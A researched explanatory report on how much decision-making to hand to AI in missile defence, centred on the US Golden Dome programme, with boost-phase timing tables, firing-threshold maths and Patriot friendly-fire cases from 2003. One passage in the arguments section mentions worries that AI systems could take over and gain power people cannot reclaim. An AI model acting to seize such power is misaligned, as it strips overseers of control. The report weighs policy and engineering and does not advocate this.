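# More capable AI in missile defence and space systems, or humans in control of weapons: the arguments and the evidence

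## The question and the terms it uses

Missile defence means destroying a missile in flight. It depends on missile warning, which means detecting a launch with satellites and radars and judging whether it is an attack. Computers have long done the calculations for both, and armed forces now want artificial intelligence (AI) to do more of the judging. In September 2026 Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported that senior US officers see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome. Golden Dome is the US programme, ordered in January 2025, for a national missile defence with sensors and interceptors in orbit.

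How much of the decision to use a weapon should people leave to machines? Some attacks give people only a few minutes or less to respond, and a defence that waits for a person to decide may fire too late. But machines make mistakes, a mistaken shot in a crisis can start a war, and some researchers worry that very capable AI might one day act against the people who run it. The answer may differ from weapon to weapon.

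### From sensor to weapon

The US Missile Defense Agency divides the interception of a ballistic missile into ten steps, which fall into five groups: detect, classify, decide, fire and assess.

Detection begins with satellites, which pick up the missile as soon as it launches and cue radars to find and follow it. The missile is easiest to see in the boost phase, the first minutes of flight, while its engines burn bright and hot. According to the agency, defenders have one to five minutes to hit it in that phase. The missile then coasts through space for as long as 20 minutes, and classification becomes hard. The warhead, the only object worth shooting at, usually separates from the rest of the missile and travels among debris and decoys. *How It Works*, a video from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, explains that lower-frequency radars can follow these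 objects but have trouble telling them apart. Higher-frequency radars give a much sharper picture.

A fire-control computer then calculates where and when an interceptor could meet the warhead, and the crew decides how to respond. If the crew judges the threat credible, a command goes to the missile field and the interceptor launches. After launch, the process is mostly automated. The interceptor can take corrections from the ground, and in the US system against long-range missiles its last stage, the "kill vehicle", uses its own sensors and small thrusters to steer into the target, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Does Missile Defense Work?*. Sensors in several places then check whether the warhead has been destroyed. If it has not, the fire-control computer already has a plan for another attempt, and the crew must decide again with less time left.

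In the agency's account, people decide at one point, between the calculation and the launch, using a picture that sensors and software have already put together. An officer who approves a shot is in effect approving the system's classification of the target, often with no separate way to check it. This is one reason to examine the sensors and software as well as the decision to fire. CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control* argues, on engineering grounds, that no missile defence is better than the sensors and command systems behind it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and would treat the software that links sensor to weapon as a weapon system itself.

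### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot fire until that person approves the particular action. A person is *on the loop* when the system fires by itself while the person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, the system selects and fires and no person can intervene. If the operator is confused, asleep or cut off by jamming, a system with the operator in the loop does not fire, but one with the operator on the loop still does. For as long as the link is down, that second system is running with the human out of the loop.

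The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, has its own vocabulary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches "semi-autonomous" weapons to a human in the loop, "human-supervised" weapons to a human on the loop, and fully autonomous ones to a human out of the loop. The match is loose because a semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, so a person can approve a formation of tanks and leave the choice of tank to the weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a difficult case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one.

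An article in War on the Rocks suggests dropping phrases like "in the loop" for autonomous weapons, because they falsely imply that someone is overseeing the weapon continuously. This is a reasonable objection when the phrases describe a whole weapon, but they are clearer when they describe a single act of firing.

A weapon may also be capable of more than its owners allow. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call on whether to engage, which puts the human in the loop. If a limit like this is a matter of procedure, a commander can lift it much faster than an engineer could rebuild the drone. General Michael Guetlein, who manages Golden Dome, has described adjustable control as part of its design. He said in September 2026 that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop"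 in peacetime, and that operators can gradually hand over more of the work to automation if the threat speeds up. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) supports the programme but objects that this leaves open who adjusts the level of automation. Someone has to judge that the threat has sped up, and an adversary may learn what triggers the change.

### Three decisions

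Arguments about "AI and weapons" tend to run together three acts with very different consequences.

In missile defence, the intended target is an incoming missile, not a person, and a mistaken shot often wastes only the interceptor. But if the object on the radar is actually an aircraft with people aboard, the shot can kill them.

Another is attacking, which here means striking a target with people in it or disabling a satellite. A counterspace weapon disables, damages or destroys satellites. On 14 September 2026 the Secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, said that the United States has space control weapons in orbit. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that no American official had said so before. A satellite has no crew, but if it belongs to a rival's missile warning system, the rival may interpret its loss as the start of a larger attack.

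The last decision is whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons, where the mistake to fear is a launch in answer to an attack that never happened. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observed in November 2026 that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, though they have not yet made formal commitments to renounce one. AI can also influence this decision indirectly, as decision support, by giving assessments or options to the person who decides. A leader who orders a launch because a program has reported an attack is in the loop, but that may not prevent a mistaken launch if the program is wrong.

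### Three kinds of automation

"AI" covers several kinds of software. The oldest kind follows fixed rules written by people. Israel's Home Front Command, which warns civilians of attacks, uses such a system. A radar detection can set off an alarm within seconds without human involvement, because officials wrote the rules in advance and have rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. Engineers can read the rules and tell what the system will do with a given input, but it may fail in situations the rules don't cover.

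A trained narrow system has learned one task from examples, such as recognising a type of aircraft in a camera image. In June 2025 Ukraine sent drones against airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal and pick out targets with onboard computer vision. Such a system can handle inputs too varied for a list of rules to cover. It can also fail on inputs unlike its training examples, and its designers may not know beforehand which inputs will cause a failure.

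General-purpose models, such as large language models, can reason about many kinds of task. An agent is such a model carrying out tasks by itself with tools and computer access. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, which tests AI models, found that by November 2026 the best public agents succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The length of task that agents could manage was doubling about every 3.6 months. These results are weak evidence of how well agents would judge a radar track, because the tasks are largely software tasks, but they do explain the military interest. Scale AI already promotes "agentic warfare", in which agents would plan and execute multi-step actions alongside commanders, and Just Security finds it unclear where that would fall in the Pentagon's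 categories.

The distinction matters because evidence about one kind of software does not apply to another. Decades of experience with rule-based air defence are little help in predicting how a language model would behave in a crisis, and odd behaviour by a language model in a test is no reason to distrust a program that only assigns interceptors to targets.

### When to fire

A small piece of decision theory shows why the same evidence can justify one of these decisions and not another. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. Let F be the harm of firing when there is no attack, and M the harm of not firing when there is one. Count the harm of a correct choice as zero. Firing then has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and holding fire has an expected harm of p × M. Firing is better when

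p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to p > F/(F + M).

Only the ratio of the two harms matters. The table covers three ratios, using illustrative figures rather than estimates for any real weapon. The last column concerns human checks and assumes that p is 90%.

| F | M | Fire if p exceeds | At p = 90% | Risk of losing the shot that a perfect check would justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 0.1% | fire | about 1 in 9,000 |
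| 1 | 1 | 50% | fire | 1 in 9 |
| 999 | 1 | 99.9% | hold fire | any |

The top row resembles firing an interceptor at a possible warhead heading for a city, with nothing else in the sky. A 1% chance that the object is a warhead is ample reason to shoot. The bottom row resembles nuclear retaliation based only on a warning, where even 99% confidence that the attack is real is too little. An attack on a target with people in it may fall anywhere between the two, depending on who the people are and what happens if the attacker waits.

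Most of the dispute is about the values of F and M. M should include only the harm that firing now would prevent, so an interceptor that works half the time halves M and doubles the threshold in the top row to about 0.2%. If a defender is running out of interceptors in a large attack, wasting one on a decoy may let a real warhead through later, which raises F towards M. In the nuclear case, launching does not stop the missiles already in flight, so M is small for a country whose weapons would survive the attack and could be used afterwards. M is much larger for a government that expects to lose its weapons within minutes. Two governments could therefore accept the formula and the same value of p and still reach opposite decisions.

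A human check can move p towards 0 when the alarm is false and towards 1 when it is real, but the chance to fire may pass during the check. Suppose the check is perfect but has a probability d of losing the shot. In the first two rows, where the evidence already favours firing, waiting is worthwhile only if p × M × d is less than (1 − p) × F. With the city at stake, a delay that loses even one interception in a thousand does more harm than the check prevents. In the nuclear row, holding fire is the right choice without a check, so checking first loses nothing.

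Real checks are far from perfect. A person may add a lot to p if they have access to a second, independent sensor, but almost nothing if they are looking at the same screen that raised the alarm. The hazard is greater under automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

### Who argues for what

The basic argument for more automation is that approving a shot too late has the same effect as refusing it. Gopalaswamy and Dant expect a large attack to involve hundreds of launches, many of them within reach of several interceptors, and think there would be no time for a person to decide on each shot. People who run or supply missile defence tend to make this argument. They can also cite human failures such as the one in January 2024, when an attack drone reached Tower 22, a US post in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor,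 and three soldiers died. The US government also argued, in a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

Those who want people to keep control reply that speed makes a machine's error worse. One wrong classification can fire every weapon that shares the software before anyone notices, and it is then hard to say who should be held responsible. Some also warn of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power over people that people cannot take back. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that have called for a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants a treaty that prohibits and regulates them, and DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, makes a legal case for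 meaningful human control of AI by the Pentagon. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

To some extent the two sides are arguing about different decisions. The argument from speed is strongest for interception, where the threshold for acting is low and there is little time to decide. The call for a ban draws on the duty to tell soldiers from civilians and to keep force proportionate, which applies mainly to attacks. Official statements do not always distinguish between the two. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and cited Directive 3000.09. But as the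 Congressional Research Service reads it, the directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not prohibit weapons that select and engage targets with no further human intervention.

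## Engineering analysis: how much time a person has to approve an interception

The argument from speed is strongest for the boost phase, when a missile's engines are still burning. The missile has usually not yet released its warheads or decoys, so one hit can stop them all. But the engines of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) burn for only about three to five minutes, and an interceptor needs much of that time to reach the missile. Each second a person spends deciding leaves one second less for the interceptor's flight. If the interceptor arrives after the engines stop, it no longer has the bright exhaust it was following.

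The number of missiles in a large attack is a further problem. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) cites an attendee at a Pentagon briefing for industry, who said that planners used to worry about perhaps a dozen missiles from North Korea or Iran and now think about hundreds from Russia or China.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

The order that created Golden Dome called for a defence against missile attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". According to the industry slides, the programme would connect existing systems, such as Patriot and the ground-based interceptors that now defend the United States, with new ones. The new systems include 11 short-range batteries around the country and interceptors in orbit that could hit a missile at any stage from lift-off to its final glide.

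Command-and-control software would join these layers, so that any sensor could guide any weapon. The slides mention an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", but officials did not explain what it would mean in practice. At a nearby conference, Dan Wald, who directs AI work at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, described his own version, which would move the person from in the loop to on the loop and could cut the crew from a dozen people to two. Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, was more cautious in early 2026, saying that AI would help to "rapidly present options to decision-makers", according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*.

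*Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports the timetable General Guetlein gave in September 2026. The first stage, due by 2028, links existing systems to defend against an attack by a rogue state and a surprise strike on national leaders. The second, due by 2035, relies on newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

The software is further along than the orbital weapons. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) describes two large tests of the software and the links from sensor to weapon, one of them in June at White Sands, New Mexico. Twelve companies hold prototype agreements worth up to $3.2 billion for the orbital interceptors, in a competition with four "gates". Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026) reported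 in August that all 12 were moving on from the first gate, which covered designs and component tests. Flight tests start in 2027. At the fourth gate, a company must show that its interceptor works as part of the whole system, and only then will Guetlein's office decide whether the weapons are affordable enough to buy.

Cost estimates differ by a factor of more than six. Guetlein's figure is $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that broadly matches the order. Space-based interceptors make up about 70% of the acquisition cost in the CBO's estimate. Guetlein says that outsiders have misunderstood his design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on it. Congress has not settled the funding. Senate appropriators cut a $17 billion request in a draft bill (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B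 Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The White House then asked Congress to allow $5 billion more under a stopgap budget (Aviation Week, *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*).

### A boost-phase interception, second by second

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), by a group of physicists and engineers, provides the most useful public timeline. It examines a limited threat of one to ten North Korean ICBMs and models two types, the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuel Hwasong-18. Solid fuel makes the Hwasong-18 quicker to launch and much quicker to finish its boost.

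Sensors detect a Hwasong-18 with confidence about 30 seconds after launch. Fifteen seconds later, its direction is clear enough to calculate a firing solution, and an interceptor can leave its satellite. The interceptor must hit the missile within 165 seconds of the missile's launch to protect cities in the middle and south of the United States, and within 145 seconds to protect Alaska as well.

| | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) |
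|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 s | 45 s |
| Firing solution ready | 45 s | 65 s |
| Last useful interception | 165 s | 285 s |
| Engines stop | 170 s | 289 s |
| Interceptor's flight if it fires at once | 120 s | 220 s |
| Interceptors in orbit to meet ten missiles, firing at once | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| The same, with 30 s to decide | 36,000 | 5,500 |

This schedule allows no time for a decision. The American Physical Society uses "decision time" to mean any time added after the first estimate of the missile's path, whether to rule out a different kind of rocket or a deliberate deception, or to resolve doubts about the defence's own equipment. In its basic case, the interceptors fire "almost automatically".

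The last two rows of the table show the effect of allowing time for a human decision. An interceptor in orbit spends most of its time over the wrong part of the Earth, so the defence needs a great many to keep one within reach at all times. How many depends on how far each can fly before the deadline. Taking 30 seconds to decide cuts the flight time against a Hwasong-18 from 120 seconds to 90. If reach shrank in proportion, each interceptor would cover 9/16 of its former area and the defence would need about 1.8 times as many. The American Physical Society's figure is 2.25 times, partly because an interceptor needs time to accelerate. A Hwasong-15 allows a longer flight, so the same delay increases the number needed by little more than a third.

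A person could therefore approve these shots if the system had enough extra interceptors. Against ten Hwasong-18s, each second of decision time requires about 670 more, so thirty seconds requires about 20,000. The American Physical Society estimates that a system of 400 would cost $8 billion to $13 billion. At that rate, the extra 20,000 would cost roughly $400 billion to $650 billion, though the Society adds that cheaper launches might reduce such costs by a factor of ten or more. More spending would not give a person time to approve shots from ships and drones near North Korea. Even if they fired at once, they could not protect Boston from a Hwasong-18 launched from the north-centre of the country. Thirty seconds of decision time would also remove the one small area from which they might protect Los Angeles.

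AI could save less of the 45 seconds than the argument from speed suggests, because the first 30 seconds pass before the missile is detected, and only better sensors can shorten them. Software can shorten the 15 seconds of tracking that follow. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) traces the detection times to an older study, which assumed that cloud could hide a missile until it had climbed to about seven kilometres. The American Physical Society accepts that better sensors and machine learning might gain time, but nobody has yet estimated how much.

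Stein and colleagues also consider a defence that fires just 15 seconds after launch, which would take a breakthrough in sensing and a highly automated command system. They infer from their own model that the CBO's costing used a time in that range. They write that there would be "functionally no decision time" and that the system might attack peaceful space launches. With the same breakthrough, the system could instead have its firing solution at 15 seconds, give a person 30 seconds to approve the shot, and still fire at 45 with the smaller constellation in the table. But a programme under pressure to cut costs is more likely to fire sooner and buy fewer interceptors.

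Thirty seconds is enough time to check a launch against a list of announced launches, or to recognise a fault that an engineer reported that morning, but not to consult anyone senior.

### Midcourse: more time, less certainty

After the engines stop, a warhead from North Korea coasts for another 20 to 30 minutes. Warning reaches the defence within about a minute of launch, so people have minutes to approve a shot during this midcourse phase and may have time for more than one attempt.

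The difficulty here is knowing what to shoot. In space a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and an attacker can put the warhead inside a balloon. The kill vehicle first detects the objects about a minute before impact, as points of light, and cannot distinguish their shapes until the last few seconds. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors, and according to the American Physical Society it would fire four or five at each object it could not rule out as a warhead. Nine to 11 such objects would use up the stock. The decision to fire about a tenth of the stock at what may be a balloon is worth giving to a person, who would have time to make it.

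AI might help sort warheads from decoys, but a classifier has to be trained on examples, and a defender is unlikely to know in advance what an enemy's decoys look like. The officer who approves the shot has no better information about them.

Time is also short in the terminal phase, when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere. *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) gives about 30 seconds for this phase. By then air resistance has stripped away the light decoys, and the object is clearly coming down on the defended area. This makes automatic fire easier to justify, provided the system can tell a warhead from an aircraft.

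### Matching interceptors to missiles

When several missiles arrive together, the defence must also choose which interceptor goes to which. Engineers call this weapon-target assignment. Give each missile i a value Vᵢ, the harm it would do if it got through, and let pᵢⱼ be the chance that interceptor j destroys it. If each hit or miss is independent of the others, the missile survives only when every interceptor sent against it misses. The aim is to choose the assignment that makes this sum as small as possible:

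expected loss = Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)

The product covers only the interceptors assigned to missile i, and each interceptor can go to one missile.

Suppose two interceptors, each with a 50% chance of a hit, face two missiles that would do 10 and 2 units of damage. Sending one interceptor at each missile gives an expected damage of 10 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 6. Sending both at the more damaging missile gives 10 × 0.25 + 2 = 4.5, so the better plan is to let the other one through. There are only four possible assignments here, which a person could compare on paper. With ten interceptors and ten missiles there are ten billion, and only a program can find a good one in time.

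But the answer depends on the assumptions people put into the formula, including that misses are independent. The American Physical Society warns that extra interceptors do not help if they share a design flaw or all mistake the same decoy for the warhead. In the extreme case, where the two interceptors either both hit or both miss, doubling up leaves a loss of 10 × 0.5 + 2 = 7. One each still leaves 6, so it becomes the better plan. A crew approving the program's recommendation could not see this from the recommendation alone.

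People must also choose the values, deciding before the attack how much a city counts relative to a missile field or the capital. The formula also has no term for hitting the wrong thing. An extra interceptor can only lower the sum or leave it unchanged, so a program that minimises the sum never gets a better result by holding fire. To make it hold fire, designers must add a penalty for shooting at a harmless object and another for running out of interceptors before the next wave. The first penalty is F in the firing rule, and setting it is a political judgement that no optimisation method can make.

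### Automation that rises with the threat

Guetlein would deal with the shortage of time by letting operators increase automation as a fight got faster. His adjustable control would have settings "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily.

The American Physical Society's figures give this idea some support. A constellation of 16,000 interceptors can counter ten Hwasong-18s if it fires immediately. If a person has 30 seconds to decide, each missile requires 3,600 interceptors, so the same constellation can counter about four. An operator could require human approval against a small attack and drop that requirement only against a larger one.

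A surprise attack would leave people no time to change the system's setting. One of the two threats that the first stage of Golden Dome addresses is a surprise strike on national leaders, which would arrive while the system was on its peacetime setting. A solid-fuel missile finishes its boost in under three minutes. Officials could not convene in that time to decide that the threat had risen, especially if those with the authority to decide were the target. Either the peacetime setting must already be good enough for such an attack, or a rule must change the setting automatically. With such a rule, the answer to Gopalaswamy and Dant's question of who adjusts the automation would be whoever wrote the rule.

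The number of launches would be a sensible trigger for switching the system to automatic. Five rockets rising together from missile bases are very unlikely to be carrying satellites, so a real attack is more likely when the defence is least able to wait. But an enemy could exploit this trigger by firing a volley of decoy rockets, which the American Physical Society lists among the countermeasures within North Korea's reach. The decoys could switch the system to automatic and draw its interceptors out of position before the real missiles were launched.

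### The 90-second example

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, used a hypothetical to argue for automatic interception during a contract dispute with Anthropic, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. In his scenario, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at. Michael said an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would take place in space and target something that is "trying to get you".

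The 90-second figure is plausible. To be useful, an interceptor must hit a Hwasong-18 within 135 seconds of detection, and its flight takes most of that time. Michael is also right that nobody would identify such a target by eye.

His claim about risk holds best in midcourse. A warhead descending towards the United States has no one aboard, and an interceptor that misses it in space will seldom hurt anybody. In the boost phase the defence does not yet know that the rocket is "trying to get you". It could be a space launch, and some of those carry astronauts. Russia has launched satellites on the Dnepr, a rocket made from the first two stages of the SS-18 missile, and Stein and colleagues note that it flies from the same silos. A sensor that measures heat and acceleration would record much the same readings from both. Announced launch times and known spaceports help to distinguish a space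 launch from an attack, and so does the rocket's path, but the earlier the interceptor must leave, the less the defence knows about where the rocket is going.

Intercepting a missile in its boost phase can endanger people on the ground even when the decision to fire is correct. Interceptors would reach many North Korean missiles over China, hundreds of kilometres inside the border, and interceptors that missed would come down in China or Russia. If a hit stopped the engines but left the warhead intact, the warhead could fall on a country that had no part in the war. The American Physical Society concludes that firing such a system by mistake could be very serious, and that the system would have to identify a threatening launch "with very high confidence".

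Some of Golden Dome's targets would be cruise missiles, which fly in the same airspace as airliners. CBO's *National Cruise Missile Defense* points out that the defence would have to positively identify each target before firing and would have very little time to do so.

### Testing and swamping

An automatic system needs stronger evidence of reliability than one with a useful human check, and missile defence has had few tests. The American Physical Society counts 20 interception tests of the ground-based midcourse system since 1999, of which 11 succeeded. Each test cost $200 million to $300 million. The tests were scripted, and none involved several attacking missiles at once. Simulations supplement the tests, but the Pentagon's testing office has judged them insufficient for estimating how well the system would work. Golden Dome's software tests are too new to change this assessment, and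 Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, has promised "bigger and more complex" ones.

The risk of firing at a harmless rocket is easier to measure, because real space launches can serve as tests. Engineers could run the software during every launch, with its weapons disconnected, and record when it would have fired. To be 95% confident that it errs on fewer than one launch in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 launches in a row without an error. At roughly 300 orbital launches a year, that would take about a decade, or less if they also included missile tests and research rockets. These tests could not show how the software would behave in a war, with sensors failing and an enemy trying to deceive it.

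Automation also does not prevent an attacker from overwhelming the defence. The CBO's report, as quoted by DefenseScoop (2026), found that its version of the system "could be overwhelmed by a full-scale attack" from a peer or near-peer adversary. The American Physical Society estimates that one more ICBM costs an attacker about $20 million and could force the defender to spend 1,000 times as much. Software can make better use of a limited number of interceptors, but it cannot create more. The prospect of hundreds of simultaneous launches is therefore a weaker argument for automation than it seems, because the attack that most clearly exceeds human capacity also exceeds the capacity of the planned weapons. The argument that people have too little time to approve an interception does not have this weakness, since it applies even to a single missile.

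### Rules approved in advance

Supporters of automation reasonably argue that people can keep control by making the decision earlier, when they have time to think, and letting the machine carry it out. Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend written and rehearsed rules for Golden Dome, modelled on Israel's Home Front Command. Officials might, for example, allow automatic fire only if an unannounced rocket rises from a known missile base, two independent sensors confirm it, and its path leads towards the United States. They could debate every clause for months and so give the decision more thought than an officer could in 30 seconds.

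The Israeli comparison makes the idea look better than it is, though. A false alarm from the Home Front Command sends people to shelters needlessly, while a false alarm in Golden Dome could lead it to fire weapons over China. Israel has also had thousands of real launches to help it correct its rules. The United States has never faced an ICBM attack, so its rules would first be fully tested in a real one. Gopalaswamy and Dant found no award so far for the rule that connects sensor to weapon, for a model to simulate it, or for a test to show that it works.

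Someone must also be accountable for the rules. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* argues that at machine speed "governance is whatever was specified before the crisis", and that a learned model may leave no record of why it chose as it did. It proposes that contracts require records of what the system observed and how confident it was, which options it had and how it scored them, and which version of the model was running. It also calls for a named authority who can override the system. Investigators could use such records to tell a bad rule from bad data, but only after the interceptor had been fired.

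A person could still intervene after the interceptor launches. Its flight against a Hwasong-18 lasts up to 120 seconds, and the American Physical Society already assumes that it can steer with information from outside sensors. If designers added a reliable abort command, an officer on the loop would have up to two minutes to stop a mistaken interception without delaying a correct one, and better tracking data would arrive during that time. An aborted shot would still waste an interceptor, and a rival's satellites might see it burn, but it would not hit anything. For the boost phase, this looks like a better use of a person than approval before launch, as long as the link to the interceptor survives jamming.

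### Which tasks need which kind of AI

The jobs Guetlein lists for AI are combining data from many sensors, choosing a weapon for each threat, guiding the engagement and checking whether it worked. These are all tasks for narrow systems, because each has a defined input and a result that engineers can score. Fixed rules and optimisation programs can assign interceptors, and trained classifiers can help tell one rocket from another. Michael's 90-second interception is also a task for a narrow system, even though he used it in a dispute over Claude, a general-purpose model. A language model would mostly add delay and a wider range of possible errors.

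General-purpose models could be useful outside the firing window. They can write and check software, analyse test results, or search for situations that a rule's writers overlooked. They might also advise on whether the threat has risen enough to justify more automation. That judgement draws on diplomacy and intelligence as well as radar tracks. In a crisis that builds over days, a commander has time to question such advice, but could also come to depend on it.

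## Combat records and experiments: people supervising automatic air defences

Golden Dome has no combat record, but since the 1980s armed forces have used air defences that can fire by themselves. Most of these weapons follow fixed rules, and their record is most useful as evidence about their operators. Operators have sometimes had less than a minute to decide whether to believe their screens.

### How the automatic modes work

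Patriot, the US Army's mobile air and missile defence system, has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode it launches only if an operator authorises the shot, so the person is in the loop. In automatic mode it launches unless an operator stops it, so the person is on the loop. The operator can also abort the interceptor in flight. Aegis, which the US Navy uses on its larger warships, offers similar choices. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two systems.

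| What the software does | Patriot setting | Aegis setting | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks objects | Manual identification | Manual identification | Decides what each object is |
| Also labels them friendly, unknown or hostile | Automatic identification | Identification doctrine | Can check the label |
| Also picks out the threats | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM | Must fire (in the loop) |
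| Also fires | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special | Can stop the shot (on the loop) |

Warships also carry close-in guns to shoot down missiles that get past their other defences. NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship systems command, calls one such gun, the Phalanx, the last line of protection on many Aegis ships. In automatic mode, its radar finds a target and the gun fires without a command from the crew. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, too little time for a person to usefully approve each burst. The crew still has to switch the gun on. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, while the ship's Phalanx was in working order but inactive. According to the website Military Machine, the Navy then required crews to keep the gun in automatic mode in combat zones.

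Patriot's contractor adapted the firing logic for its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, heard this from one of the contractor's engineers. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where almost anything on the radar would have been a target and a mistaken shot would have mattered little. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft.

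When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for an operator to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic. According to Hawley, the Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot and began to trust the automatic mode more than it should have. The number of Scuds that Patriot destroyed is still disputed. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

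### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot did its main job well in the invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight of the interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

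The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. Its "identification friend or foe" (IFF) device, which answers a coded radio query, did not work. Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed crews to fire at such missiles in self-defence. According to the British accident summary, the crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. If they had waited, according to the same summary, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

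The Register (2004) quotes a British defence minister describing the crew as inexperienced, "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions", and short of equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado. The British board of inquiry also listed the battery's "autonomous operation" as a contributory factor. In air defence, an autonomous battery is one that fights without contact with its headquarters, so the board was probably referring more to the crew's isolation than to their use of automation.

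Sources disagree on how automatic the 2003 shootings were. The Defense Science Board describes the operating protocol as "largely automatic". Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. That was presumably the case with the Tornado, because Hawley states that the second shooting happened in automatic mode. If so, a human in the loop approved the shot that killed the Tornado's crew.

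The second shooting followed from an attempt to put people back in control. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before each shot, so they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for a shot. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries below him were in automatic mode and would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. The first available launcher fired.

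There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker, which switches on near the end of the flight, picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. An Army board wanted to reprimand the director for not aborting the interceptor after launch, because it thought he had enough information to do so. Hawley considers that hindsight and doubts that the crew ever knew they had fired at an aircraft. Patriot already had an abort command like the one that might give Golden Dome's operators a second chance, but it did not help because nobody realised the interceptor needed to be aborted.

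The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the friendly-fire rate at 18% of engagements, or two in 11. That rate makes the software look very unreliable largely because there were so few enemy missiles to shoot at. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and crews had made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been about 0.2%. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft roughly once in 20,000 sorties. Eleven engagements are also too few to give a precise rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%.

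The Defense Science Board's criticism centres on the rarity of real targets. Automatic operation suited the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for, but it was poorly suited to conditions in which friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by 4,000 to one. In the firing rule, p then starts very low, and raising it above the threshold takes a lot of evidence. Crews had little evidence because IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and data links between Patriot, ships and radar aircraft were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone".

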